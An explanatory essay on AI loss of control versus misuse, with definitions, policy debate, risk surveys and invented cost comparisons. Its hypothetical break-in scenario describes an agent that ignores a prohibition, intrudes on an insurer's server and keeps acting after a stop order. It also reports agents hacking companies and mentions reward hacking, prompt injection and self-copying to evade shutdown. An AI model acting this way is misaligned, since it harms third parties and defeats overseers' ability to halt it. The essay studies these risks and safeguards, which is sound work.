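# Loss of Control over AI Agents as a Risk Separate from Misuse

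## What loss of control means, and how it differs from misuse

Loss of control is a situation in which one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that more than 100 experts helped to write. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the concern in the early decades of computing. It has drawn new attention with the spread of AI agents. These are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, taking actions such as running code or using accounts.

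Most of the harm that people trace to AI today does not involve loss of control. A fraudster who clones a voice to empty a bank account is misusing AI, because he intends the harm and uses the system to bring it about. A lender's software that turns down applicants it should have accepted does harm through error or unjust deployment, without anyone having to intend it. Analysts call both "present harms", meaning harms that AI systems already cause or help to cause. People disagree about whether loss of control deserves separate attention alongside them, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing how an agent works and exactly what "loss of control" covers.

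### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text and then refine it, partly by rewarding the outputs they prefer. When the model is used on its own, its reply appears on a screen and a person decides what to do with it. The model cannot itself change anything on a server or in a bank account.

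Developers turn a model into an agent by adding software, known as scaffolding, that runs the model in a loop. Suppose a firm wants to find out why its website is slow. The scaffolding sends the model the request and a list of available tools, such as a command line, a web browser and a file for notes. The model replies with the name of a tool and a command for it. The scaffolding runs the command, adds the result to the record of the job so far, and sends the whole record back to the model, which produces the next command. The loop repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies that the job is finished or the scaffolding reaches a limit on time or money.

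A tool lets an agent reach something, and permissions determine what it may do there. The agent in the example can inspect the website's settings with a read-only account, but with an administrator's password it can also change them, open new accounts or delete the site. Bengio and colleagues treat access (an internet connection, a cloud computing account) and permissions (authority to run code, move money or contact other systems) as separate features of the setting in which an agent runs. People set both, and neither is part of the model, so two companies can run an identical model and face very different dangers. As long as the agent stays on the machines where its owner put it, all its actions pass through software that someone else can interrupt.

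Researchers disagree about how much independence a system needs before it counts as an agent, but the basic parts are common ground.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds them. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from a conference with participants from 13 countries, adds that AGI would have to be highly autonomous and able to do most economically valuable remote work. Neither term is part of the definition of loss of control. An AGI that did as its operators told it would not be a case of loss of control. A system well short of AGI might become one if it were good enough at a few things, such as hiding its behaviour, carrying out long plans and evading attempts to stop it, though experts do not agree on which abilities it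 would need or at what level.

Misalignment is a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. It can arise without anyone noticing. The International AI Safety Report describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old spot. It had learned to go to a location, which during training looked the same as learning to collect the coin. Reward hacking is scoring well on a task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose, as when a coding agent asked to make a program pass its tests rewrites the tests.

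### Where loss of control sits among the risks

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three families.

| Family | What the harm comes from | Risks in the family |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | A person who means to cause harm | Scams, blackmail and other crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
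| Malfunctions | A system that fails to operate as its developer or user intended | Unreliable behaviour; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Widespread deployment across the economy and society | Effects on jobs; effects on people's ability to think and choose for themselves |

This scheme classifies loss of control as a kind of malfunction, alongside invented facts and faulty computer code. Cyberattacks belong to a separate category, even though an agent out of control might well carry one out. The scheme sorts harms by whether they start with a person's purpose or with a system's failure to serve anyone's purpose.

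The authors distinguish loss of control sharply from other malfunctions. An AI system malfunctions whenever it does something unwanted, which happens daily. Loss of control also requires three conditions at once. The system must have abilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Propensity here means how often, and under what conditions, a system uses an ability it has. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the authors judged that AI systems did not yet have these abilities. They also recorded wide disagreement about the future, with some experts regarding human extinction as a plausible outcome and others regarding any such catastrophe as implausible.

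All of this concerns active loss of control, in which the system itself undermines human control, for instance by disabling a monitor or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer intervene in practice, even though the system doesn't resist. Imagine a bank that lets software approve its loans, then write the approval rules, and eventually audit the results. Ten years on, the managers still have the formal right to overrule the software, but nobody on the staff understands the loan book well enough to know when they should. The International AI Safety Report covers such scenarios partly under risks to human autonomy, so the passive form falls under two families of risk. The Singapore Consensus keeps both forms under one heading and adds another route to loss of control, which is that people might deliberately release highly autonomous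 agents.

Other definitions are broader. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, applies the term whenever people can't count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts autonomously. This definition does not require that regaining control be costly or impossible. An agent that obeyed nine stop orders out of ten would arguably meet the panel's definition, since nobody could rely on stopping it, but it would fall far short of the one in the International AI Safety Report. People can therefore agree on every fact of an incident and still disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

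### One break-in, three ways

An insurance company keeps its customers' records on rented servers. An intruder gets in through a flaw in an out-of-date program and copies the records. The damage to the insurer and its customers is the same in each version of the story below.

In version (a), the intruder is a criminal with an AI tool. He names the target, the tool finds the flaw and writes the code to exploit it, and he sells the records. The criminal intended the harm. The company behind the tool could have prevented it by training the model to refuse such requests or by watching for accounts that make them, although users can sometimes get past a refusal by rephrasing a request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps. The insurer could have updated its program. The criminal can end the attack whenever he likes. If he doesn't, the AI company can close his account, unless he is running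 a model he downloaded. Developers cannot recall a model once they have published it for download, and its safeguards are easier to remove.

In version (b), a security firm uses an agent to test its clients' defences by attacking them, with their consent. An employee tells the agent to test all the servers a client uses, but means only the ones the client owns. The client's website fetches data from the insurer's server, so the agent counts that server as one the client uses. It breaks in, copies the records as proof of the flaw, and writes a report on what it did. Nobody intended any harm, though the firm was careless.

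Ordinary precautions would have prevented it. Bengio and colleagues describe several in the Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing agents. Under the rule of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its current task needs, which here would mean it could attack only a listed set of the client's own addresses. Sandboxing confines the agent to a sealed-off environment. An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person's consent before a high-stakes or irreversible step. If the employee notices the mistake halfway through, she can also halt the agent by typing "stop".

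In version (c), the firm and the agent are the same, but the instructions now state that the insurer's servers are off limits. The agent's task is to retrieve a file that it cannot find on the client's machines. Its written reasoning, which the scaffolding saves, includes the prohibition, followed by a statement that the insurer probably has a copy. The agent then sends its next command to the insurer's server. The employee sees the traffic and orders the agent to stop. The order appears in the agent's record, but the agent keeps sending commands.

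Saying that this agent "knew" the action was forbidden is a claim about its behaviour. The prohibition was in the text it was working from and its reasoning referred to the prohibition, but the agent took the action anyway. Bengio and colleagues also define abilities such as deception by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious.

No person intended the harm in version (c), and the firm had expressly ruled it out. The agent's conduct was misaligned, and its shortcut to the file looks like reward hacking. A more strongly worded instruction would have been a poor safeguard, because the agent already had a clear one. The protections that matter work whether or not the agent complies, such as a network block or a password that does not open the insurer's machine. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus also calls for kill switches for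 individual tasks, sessions and the whole system, which the agent cannot tamper with and which run on machinery it does not control. The employee cannot end the break-in by asking the agent to stop, but a colleague or the company that rents out the machine on which the agent runs can end it by shutting down that machine or cancelling the agent's credentials.

Events close to version (c) happened in 2026. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face, without a human directing the individual steps. Agents from Anthropic also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

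Of the three versions, only (c) points towards loss of control. In version (a), a criminal has firm control of the AI tool, and arresting him would end the attack. The tool could become far more capable and still be just as obedient to him. In version (b), the agent acts on what it thinks the employee means and changes course once she corrects it. In version (c), the employee gives a clear order and the agent receives it, but its behavior doesn't change. If an agent like that could also hide what it was doing, or keep running after someone tried to shut it down, the people around it would have few ways left to stop it.

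Even so, version (c) as described is not a loss of control in the sense of the International AI Safety Report. In the report's glossary, control includes the ability to halt a system that acts in unwanted ways. The employee's colleague can halt the agent, and the firm loses a few minutes and an unfinished job by doing so. The agent was outside one person's control for a while, but someone else could always stop it. The records are still gone, but how bad an incident is and whether it was a loss of control are separate questions. Under the report's definition, version (a) could do ten times the damage and be no closer to a loss of control.

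The off switch works only if somebody knows there is something to switch off. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do, and that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. If the agent in version (c) had first copied itself to a machine that the firm did not know about, the colleague's switch would have ended one copy and left the other running. Being hard to control is a matter of degree, and the bare definition does not specify how long an agent would have to last, or against how much effort, to qualify.

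Real cases can also mix the versions. A criminal might plant hidden instructions on a web page so that the security firm's agent reads them and attacks the insurer for him, a technique called prompt injection. This is misuse, because a person intended the harm and the agent is serving him, even though it is acting against its own user's wishes, as in version (c). Or the criminal might build an agent, instruct it to spread and resist removal, and later find that it no longer responds to him either. That case would begin as misuse but end as a loss of control if nobody else could stop the agent without unacceptable losses, because it would then be outside anyone's control, including the criminal's.

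## The case for tracking loss of control alongside present harms

Some analysts who work on fraud, cyberattacks and faulty decisions think governments and AI companies should also track loss of control, as a danger with its own causes and safeguards, without stopping work on present harms. Three groups hold versions of this position, some more firmly than others.

In the International AI Safety Report, which also covers misuse, Bengio and colleagues write that managing loss of control could require substantial advance preparation, even though its likelihood, nature and timing are unusually hard to determine. They make no specific policy recommendations.

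Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired that report, also co-chairs the UN panel on AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, covers many more topics, including sexual deepfakes, deaths linked to flattering chatbots and the poor performance of AI in most of the world's languages. Its summary presents two dangers together. Novices may use AI to commit fraud, launch cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology, and people lack reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. The report represents a broad consensus among the panel's members, though none had to endorse every point, and the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

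The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has published on both malicious use and loss of control. In its paper *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) write that even a five percent chance of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a security priority. They concede that there is hard evidence of AI's potential for malicious use, but not yet of its potential for loss of control.

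### Why safeguards against misuse may not be enough

The case for tracking loss of control separately starts with the fact that it needs no malicious user, so catching every criminal would not reduce the danger. When the United Nations (2026) released the panel's report, Bengio said that science could not rule out catastrophic harm from AI, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compare the danger to accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where well-tested systems behaved in ways that their operators could not correct in time. The comparison shows that people can lose control of a complex machine without anyone intending it. It is weaker support for tracking the risk separately, because airlines and their regulators reduced accidents through ordinary safeguards such as investigations, licensing and better engineering.

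A better reason to track loss of control separately is that it needs different remedies from misuse. Closing an account stops a fraudster until he finds another tool. Closing the account of the security firm whose agent ignored an order to stop would end that job, but the tendency to ignore orders lies in the model, which every other customer is also running. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would not help either, since the firm's request was harmless. Bengio and colleagues list methods that act on the system itself: monitoring the reasoning a model writes out, examining its internal workings, using other AI systems to check it, and building a structured argument that it is unlikely to get round its controls. They describe work on controlling potentially misaligned systems as still at an early stage. Remedies aimed at users still have some value, because a person might deliberately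 instruct a system to escape control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of it.

Safeguards of this kind take years to build. Both of Bengio's groups describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for conclusive evidence may get it too late to act on. The United Nations panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Suppose that the doubling takes six months, and that a method for supervising agents takes four years to go from first experiments to routine use. If agents could complete one-hour tasks when the research began, they could complete 256-hour tasks, equal to more than six working weeks, by the time the method was ready. If researchers waited three years for a serious incident before starting, agents could by then complete tasks of about eight working years. The trend may not hold for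 that long. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies and governments will have growing economic and strategic reasons to put such systems into critical sectors, so the opportunity for harm would grow along with the systems' abilities.

This lead-time argument is a good reason for research, testing and revisable plans, but a weaker one for fixed rules. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and a rule written for today's agents might well be one. The argument also depends on the warning coming late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which would leave some time to react if somebody were watching for it.

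They therefore borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to detect, track and warn of threats. They list seven signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The warning levels start at 0, where nobody has seen any of the signs. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and at level 5 control has failed and corrective measures do not work.

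Some of the work would help with both misuse and loss of control. An agent that can run a long cyberattack unaided is useful to a criminal, and it would also be harder to stop if it acted on its own. A test of how long an agent can work unsupervised therefore informs both. Incident reports can too, if they record the right details. The UN panel notes that providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, and that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep independent databases. The panel wants reporting to take account of attribution and operational control. In practice, a form would have to record whether anyone intended the harm and whether anyone could have stopped the system. If it recorded only the damage, a criminal's break-in would look the same as one by an agent acting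 against instructions.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* starts from nearer dangers and reaches a similar position. It argues that narrow systems could already help people make bioweapons or attack computer networks, and that this is no reason to stop worrying about AGI. However, it treats loss of control as dependent on AGI, a condition that Bengio and colleagues' definition does not include.

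### A comparison with invented figures

Even people who accept these arguments have limited money, and critics fear that attention to one risk crowds out the other. Whether tracking loss of control is worth funding depends on what the same money would achieve elsewhere. The figures below are invented, and only their proportions matter.

Suppose misuse costs society 100 units a year, and spending 10 units on fraud detection and account checks cuts that cost by 20%, saving 20 units. Suppose also that loss of control would cost 1,000,000 units and has probability p of happening in any one year, and that spending 10 units on monitoring and containment cuts p by 5%, for example from 1% to 0.95%. The expected saving is then 1,000,000 × 0.05 × p, or 50,000p. The two savings are equal when p is 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

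| Yearly probability of loss of control (p) | Saving if 10 units cut p by 5% | Saving if 10 units cut p by 0.5% | Saving if the 10 units go to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.04% | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 0.5 | 20 |

Loss of control is the better investment if p is 0.1%, by 50 to 20, but misuse is better if p is 0.01%, by 20 to 5. The comparison depends just as much on how far the spending reduces p. If it cuts p by only 0.5%, the break-even point rises tenfold to 0.4%, and misuse becomes the better investment at p = 0.1%. If it cuts p by 20%, the break-even point falls to 0.01%.

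A government has to rank spending on misuse against spending on loss of control only if it can afford just one. Spending on loss of control repays its cost of 10 once p passes 0.02%. Between 0.02% and 0.04%, misuse is the better investment, but both are worth making. The case for funding both therefore requires only that p exceed 0.02%.

A risk analyst who commented on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, recommends setting the thresholds for a decision before estimating the probability, p. He argues that p matters only insofar as it affects the decision, so people need to know only whether it is above or below a threshold.

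### Surveys and forecasts

Even that question is hard to answer from the published estimates, because they mostly cover outcomes, such as extinction, that could result from loss of control or from other causes.

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority gave much higher answers than the rest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a different question, also from 2023, in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people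 at every task. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the researcher survey, listed a 2024 edition with results still to come.

The answers depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the 5% question, and the median was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried about AI risk already.

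More recent surveys have covered lesser catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophic outcomes included over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so a severe enough cyberattack would qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a similarly low threshold in a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, gave 70%. These estimates are high, but criminals could cause any of the events they cover.

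In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) single out a 2022 tournament held by the same institute as the most elaborate exercise to that date in forecasting extinction itself. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

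Spread evenly over the 78 years, the median expert's answer comes to about 0.039% a year and the median superforecaster's to about 0.005%. The expert figure almost exactly matches the break-even point of the invented comparison, and the superforecaster figure is about an eighth of it. The near-match is a coincidence, and extinction is not the same event as loss of control, but informed people do give answers on both sides of a threshold like this one. Their past accuracy doesn't settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally well overall.

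Individual estimates vary even more. Bengio gave a 20% probability of catastrophe in 2023, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given 10–25%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports an estimate of 99% or higher from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. It also notes that some people who give such estimates mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

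In the newest study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 5% question. Almost all the models chose loss of control as the most likely of four causes. Because language models learn from what people have written, their answers are better evidence about the written debate than about the danger.

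### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not rely on any of these estimates. They do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise, but they think a state that limits what people may do owes them a justification, and that an estimate with no method behind it does not provide one.

Most estimates of risk rest on past cases. An insurer can work out a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles losing control of a superintelligent system. Physicists can estimate the danger from very large asteroids, which nobody has seen hit the Earth, by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. There is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament,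 the estimates of the upper-quartile expert and the lower-quartile superforecaster were at least a hundredfold apart, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why a good record of forecasting other events would not show that someone can estimate very rare ones. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She would rate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times too high, but her overall score would hardly suffer because very rare events are a small part of what she forecasts. They calculate that telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

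Skeptics suspect that the published probabilities are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are the most likely to study it. And the larger the harm one imagines, the less its probability seems to matter, as in Pascal's wager, where an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God is. The invented comparison has this weakness too. If loss of control did a billion units of harm instead of a million, the break-even probability would drop to 0.00004% a year, and no evidence could show whether the actual probability was above or below that.

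The easiest reply is to choose measures that are worthwhile whatever the probability of loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restricting AI development, so the two sides have little to disagree about on incident reporting or tests of autonomy.

A measure can save more than it costs whatever the value of p, the probability of loss of control, and still be a worse choice than the alternative. Suppose a reporting scheme costs 10 units, cuts misuse by 12% and cuts p by 1%. It saves 12 units from reduced misuse and 10,000p from the reduced risk of loss of control, so it covers its cost even if p is zero. The ordinary misuse programme saves 20 units, and the reporting scheme saves more than that only if p is above 0.08%. A government with 10 units to spend therefore still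 needs a rough estimate of p to choose between them.

One of the essay's readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to make the risk worse. Their essay places the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle of government, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

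Uncertainty about p can also be a reason to pay for better information. Suppose a government thinks it 90% likely that p is 0.001% and 10% likely that p is 1%. Spending its 10 units on loss of control would save 50.45 on average, nearly all from the unlikely case in which p is high. If it could learn the true p before spending, it would fund the misuse programme when p was low and the loss-of-control programme when p was high, and would save 68 on average. The information is therefore worth 17.55 units a year, more than either programme costs. Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Here, the government's average p is about 0.1%, a hundred times the value it thinks most likely.

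The sum also assumes that researchers can tell a low p from a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor have grounds for doubt, since few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds. But those participants were mostly exchanging arguments, and repeated tests of whether agents obey an order to stop would give them new evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of milestones such as scores on a particular test, because the answers arrive soon enough for forecasters to build a track record. A panel that included Philip Tetlock, who studied the first superforecasters, discussed this use of forecasting in June. The Harvard Kennedy School's account of the session (2026) describes likelihoods as useful whenever decision makers have to act under uncertainty, provided they update them as information comes in.

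The remaining reply is precaution, the view that a society should not wait for a reliable estimate when the harm would be permanent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' five percent argument is of this type, though they do not derive the figure or say what period it covers. Spread over a century, it would be about 0.05% a year, just above the break-even point in the comparison. But with no lower limit on p, precaution would justify spending to guard against any catastrophe anyone could describe, including the alien invasion in Narayanan and Kapoor's example.

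How far precaution can justify a measure therefore depends on what people would have to give up for it. An off switch that an agent cannot tamper with requires little sacrifice, and its owner can remove it if it proves pointless. A ban on publishing powerful models for download would require much more. The UN panel reports that developers in poorer countries adapt such models to predict crop yields and read medical images, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a government could justify that sacrifice to the people who would make it. Precaution still has some force here, because a government can lift a ban but nobody can recall a published model. However, this difference does not show that the danger is large enough to justify losing those uses.

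## The case for putting present harms and ordinary safeguards first

People rank loss of control below other problems for two independent reasons. Some critics of the AI industry say that documented harms have identifiable victims and responsible companies, and that talk of AI escaping control draws attention and money away from those harms. Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, that people can keep control of very capable systems by how they deploy them, as they have with earlier technologies.

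### Harms with victims and defendants

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, led work on AI ethics at Google and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), an interview from October, she accuses the heads of SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Anthropic of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. She also says they are lobbying to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

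Gebru's complaint is about who gets the blame. In the headline of an interview in 澎湃新闻 (The Paper, 2026), a Chinese news site, she warns against letting "out of control" models become an excuse for companies. In a WIRED interview quoted by Moskovitz (2026), she also compares talk of models going "rogue" to asking whether a bridge decided to collapse.

Under Gebru's approach, the security firm's agent that broke into an insurer's server against instructions is a defective product. The insurer and its customers are the victims, and the firm and the company that built the model are possible defendants. A court can ask what each defendant tested and what access it allowed, without needing a theory of the agent's motives.

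Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, went to court after finding his own writing in the data that companies had used to train their models. In *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026), he counts 142 such copyright cases in the United States, eight of which he is helping to bring. He thinks stories about an AI designing a supervirus mostly give people an outlet for their fear and do not lead to realistic policy changes. He does find it plausible that a model could hack its way out of its container, and says this is already happening, but he objects to the story that people build around such an escape.

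Other critics focus on money and resources. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and the use of AI in war, while executives grow rich.

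In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), the linguist Emily Bender writes that John McCarthy coined the term in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project, and that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It now covers protein modelling, chess programs, machine translation and chatbots, and she thinks that grouping them together affects how people allocate resources. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026), she says she is criticizing the systems, the companies behind them and compliant governments, not individual users. The position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) raises a similar objection to "AGI", because researchers dispute the meaning of both "intelligence" and "generality". These objections weaken sweeping predictions about what "AI" will do, but they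 have less force against a claim that one agent kept sending commands after an order to stop, since that claim doesn't depend on the word "intelligence".

*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, recommends that policymakers and researchers, whose time is limited, spend most of it on more urgent risks. It welcomes the move away from existential risk at that year's AI summit in Paris. It still supports research on misalignment, and accepts that developers must deal with existential risk before they build generally intelligent systems.

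The case for waiting depended on a forecast that such systems were remote. The commentary cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence, and it described progress as slowing. That forecast is much less convincing now, because the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has been growing quickly. Loss of control also does not require general intelligence. The point about scarcity still holds, but without the assurance that there is plenty of time.

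### Does talk of escape distract from present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts the public from present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once.

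One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

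If the distraction claim were right, the headlines about existential risk should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows what happened to those ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
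|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only clear effect is an increase. The fall of 0.42 points in the second study would support the distraction claim, but it narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants evidently took in the headlines, because their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the third study, people in every group still thought immediate harms more likely than existential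 ones.

These are good experiments on a narrow question. Participants could rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them, whereas a research council that funds one project has to turn down another. Reading five headlines once is also much weaker exposure than years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes cautiously says that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the study to support a bolder claim, that concern about one AI risk usually strengthens concern about others, but only the first line of the table supports a claim that strong.

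*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Since existential risk messages move so few people, they are unlikely to be crowding out other worries. But campaigners who rely on them may still be wasting effort they could have put into messages about jobs.

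Critics care more about whether talk of catastrophe distracts governments. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024), a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from cyberattacks, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material, though it could not rule out catastrophe. In the same year, American state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills and passed dozens of them, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. So the extinction warnings of 2023 did not stop lawmakers from working on AI. But we can't tell from the count how many bills dealt with present harms, or what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

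September 2026 fits the critics' account better. Butterick reports that around the start of the month, the US government filed a statement in a copyright case supporting the view that training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed ambassadors at the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Six days later, as Goodman and her co-host reported, President Trump and a group of technology executives signed voluntary safety standards. But the companies had good reasons to want voluntary rules and a favourable copyright ruling regardless of any warnings about extinction, so the sequence does not show that the warnings led to leniency.

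The evidence on research money is even thinner. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI safety research concentrates on what models could do and neglects questions such as how criminals actually use them. They give no budget figures, and research on harmful capabilities helps people study misuse as well as loss of control. Gebru's complaint about funding concerns corporations and the military. In *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), an interview in Scientific American, she says that the field's incentives need to come from somewhere else. If those two set the agenda, cancelling every project on loss of control might free very little money for the work she wants.

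On this evidence the distraction claim is probably wrong about public concern, and unproven about laws and budgets.

### Paying attention to unlikely disasters

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the critics are asking for too much certainty. In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), he argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that the O-ring seals might fail in freezing weather. NASA officials objected to a delay, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers had said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100.

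A 2023 editorial in Nature suggested that fear of all-powerful AI helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. In response, Price argues that the motives of people who give warnings are irrelevant unless those motives affect the credibility of the advice. He concludes that people who want to set catastrophic AI risk aside carry the heavier burden of proof, much as prosecutors do because a wrongful conviction is so harmful.

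A chief executive's financial interest is a good reason to distrust his proposals for self-regulation, which are Gebru's main target, but not to distrust Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor whom Price cites, or the scientists on the UN panel. An argument from motive could also be made against Brookings, which lists Meta as a donor, although it states that Meta did not influence the commentary.

Price's principle requires a minimum level of attention to loss of control but does not set a budget. A government could meet that minimum by paying a small team to monitor the risk and spending everything else on present harms, which is close to the Brookings position.

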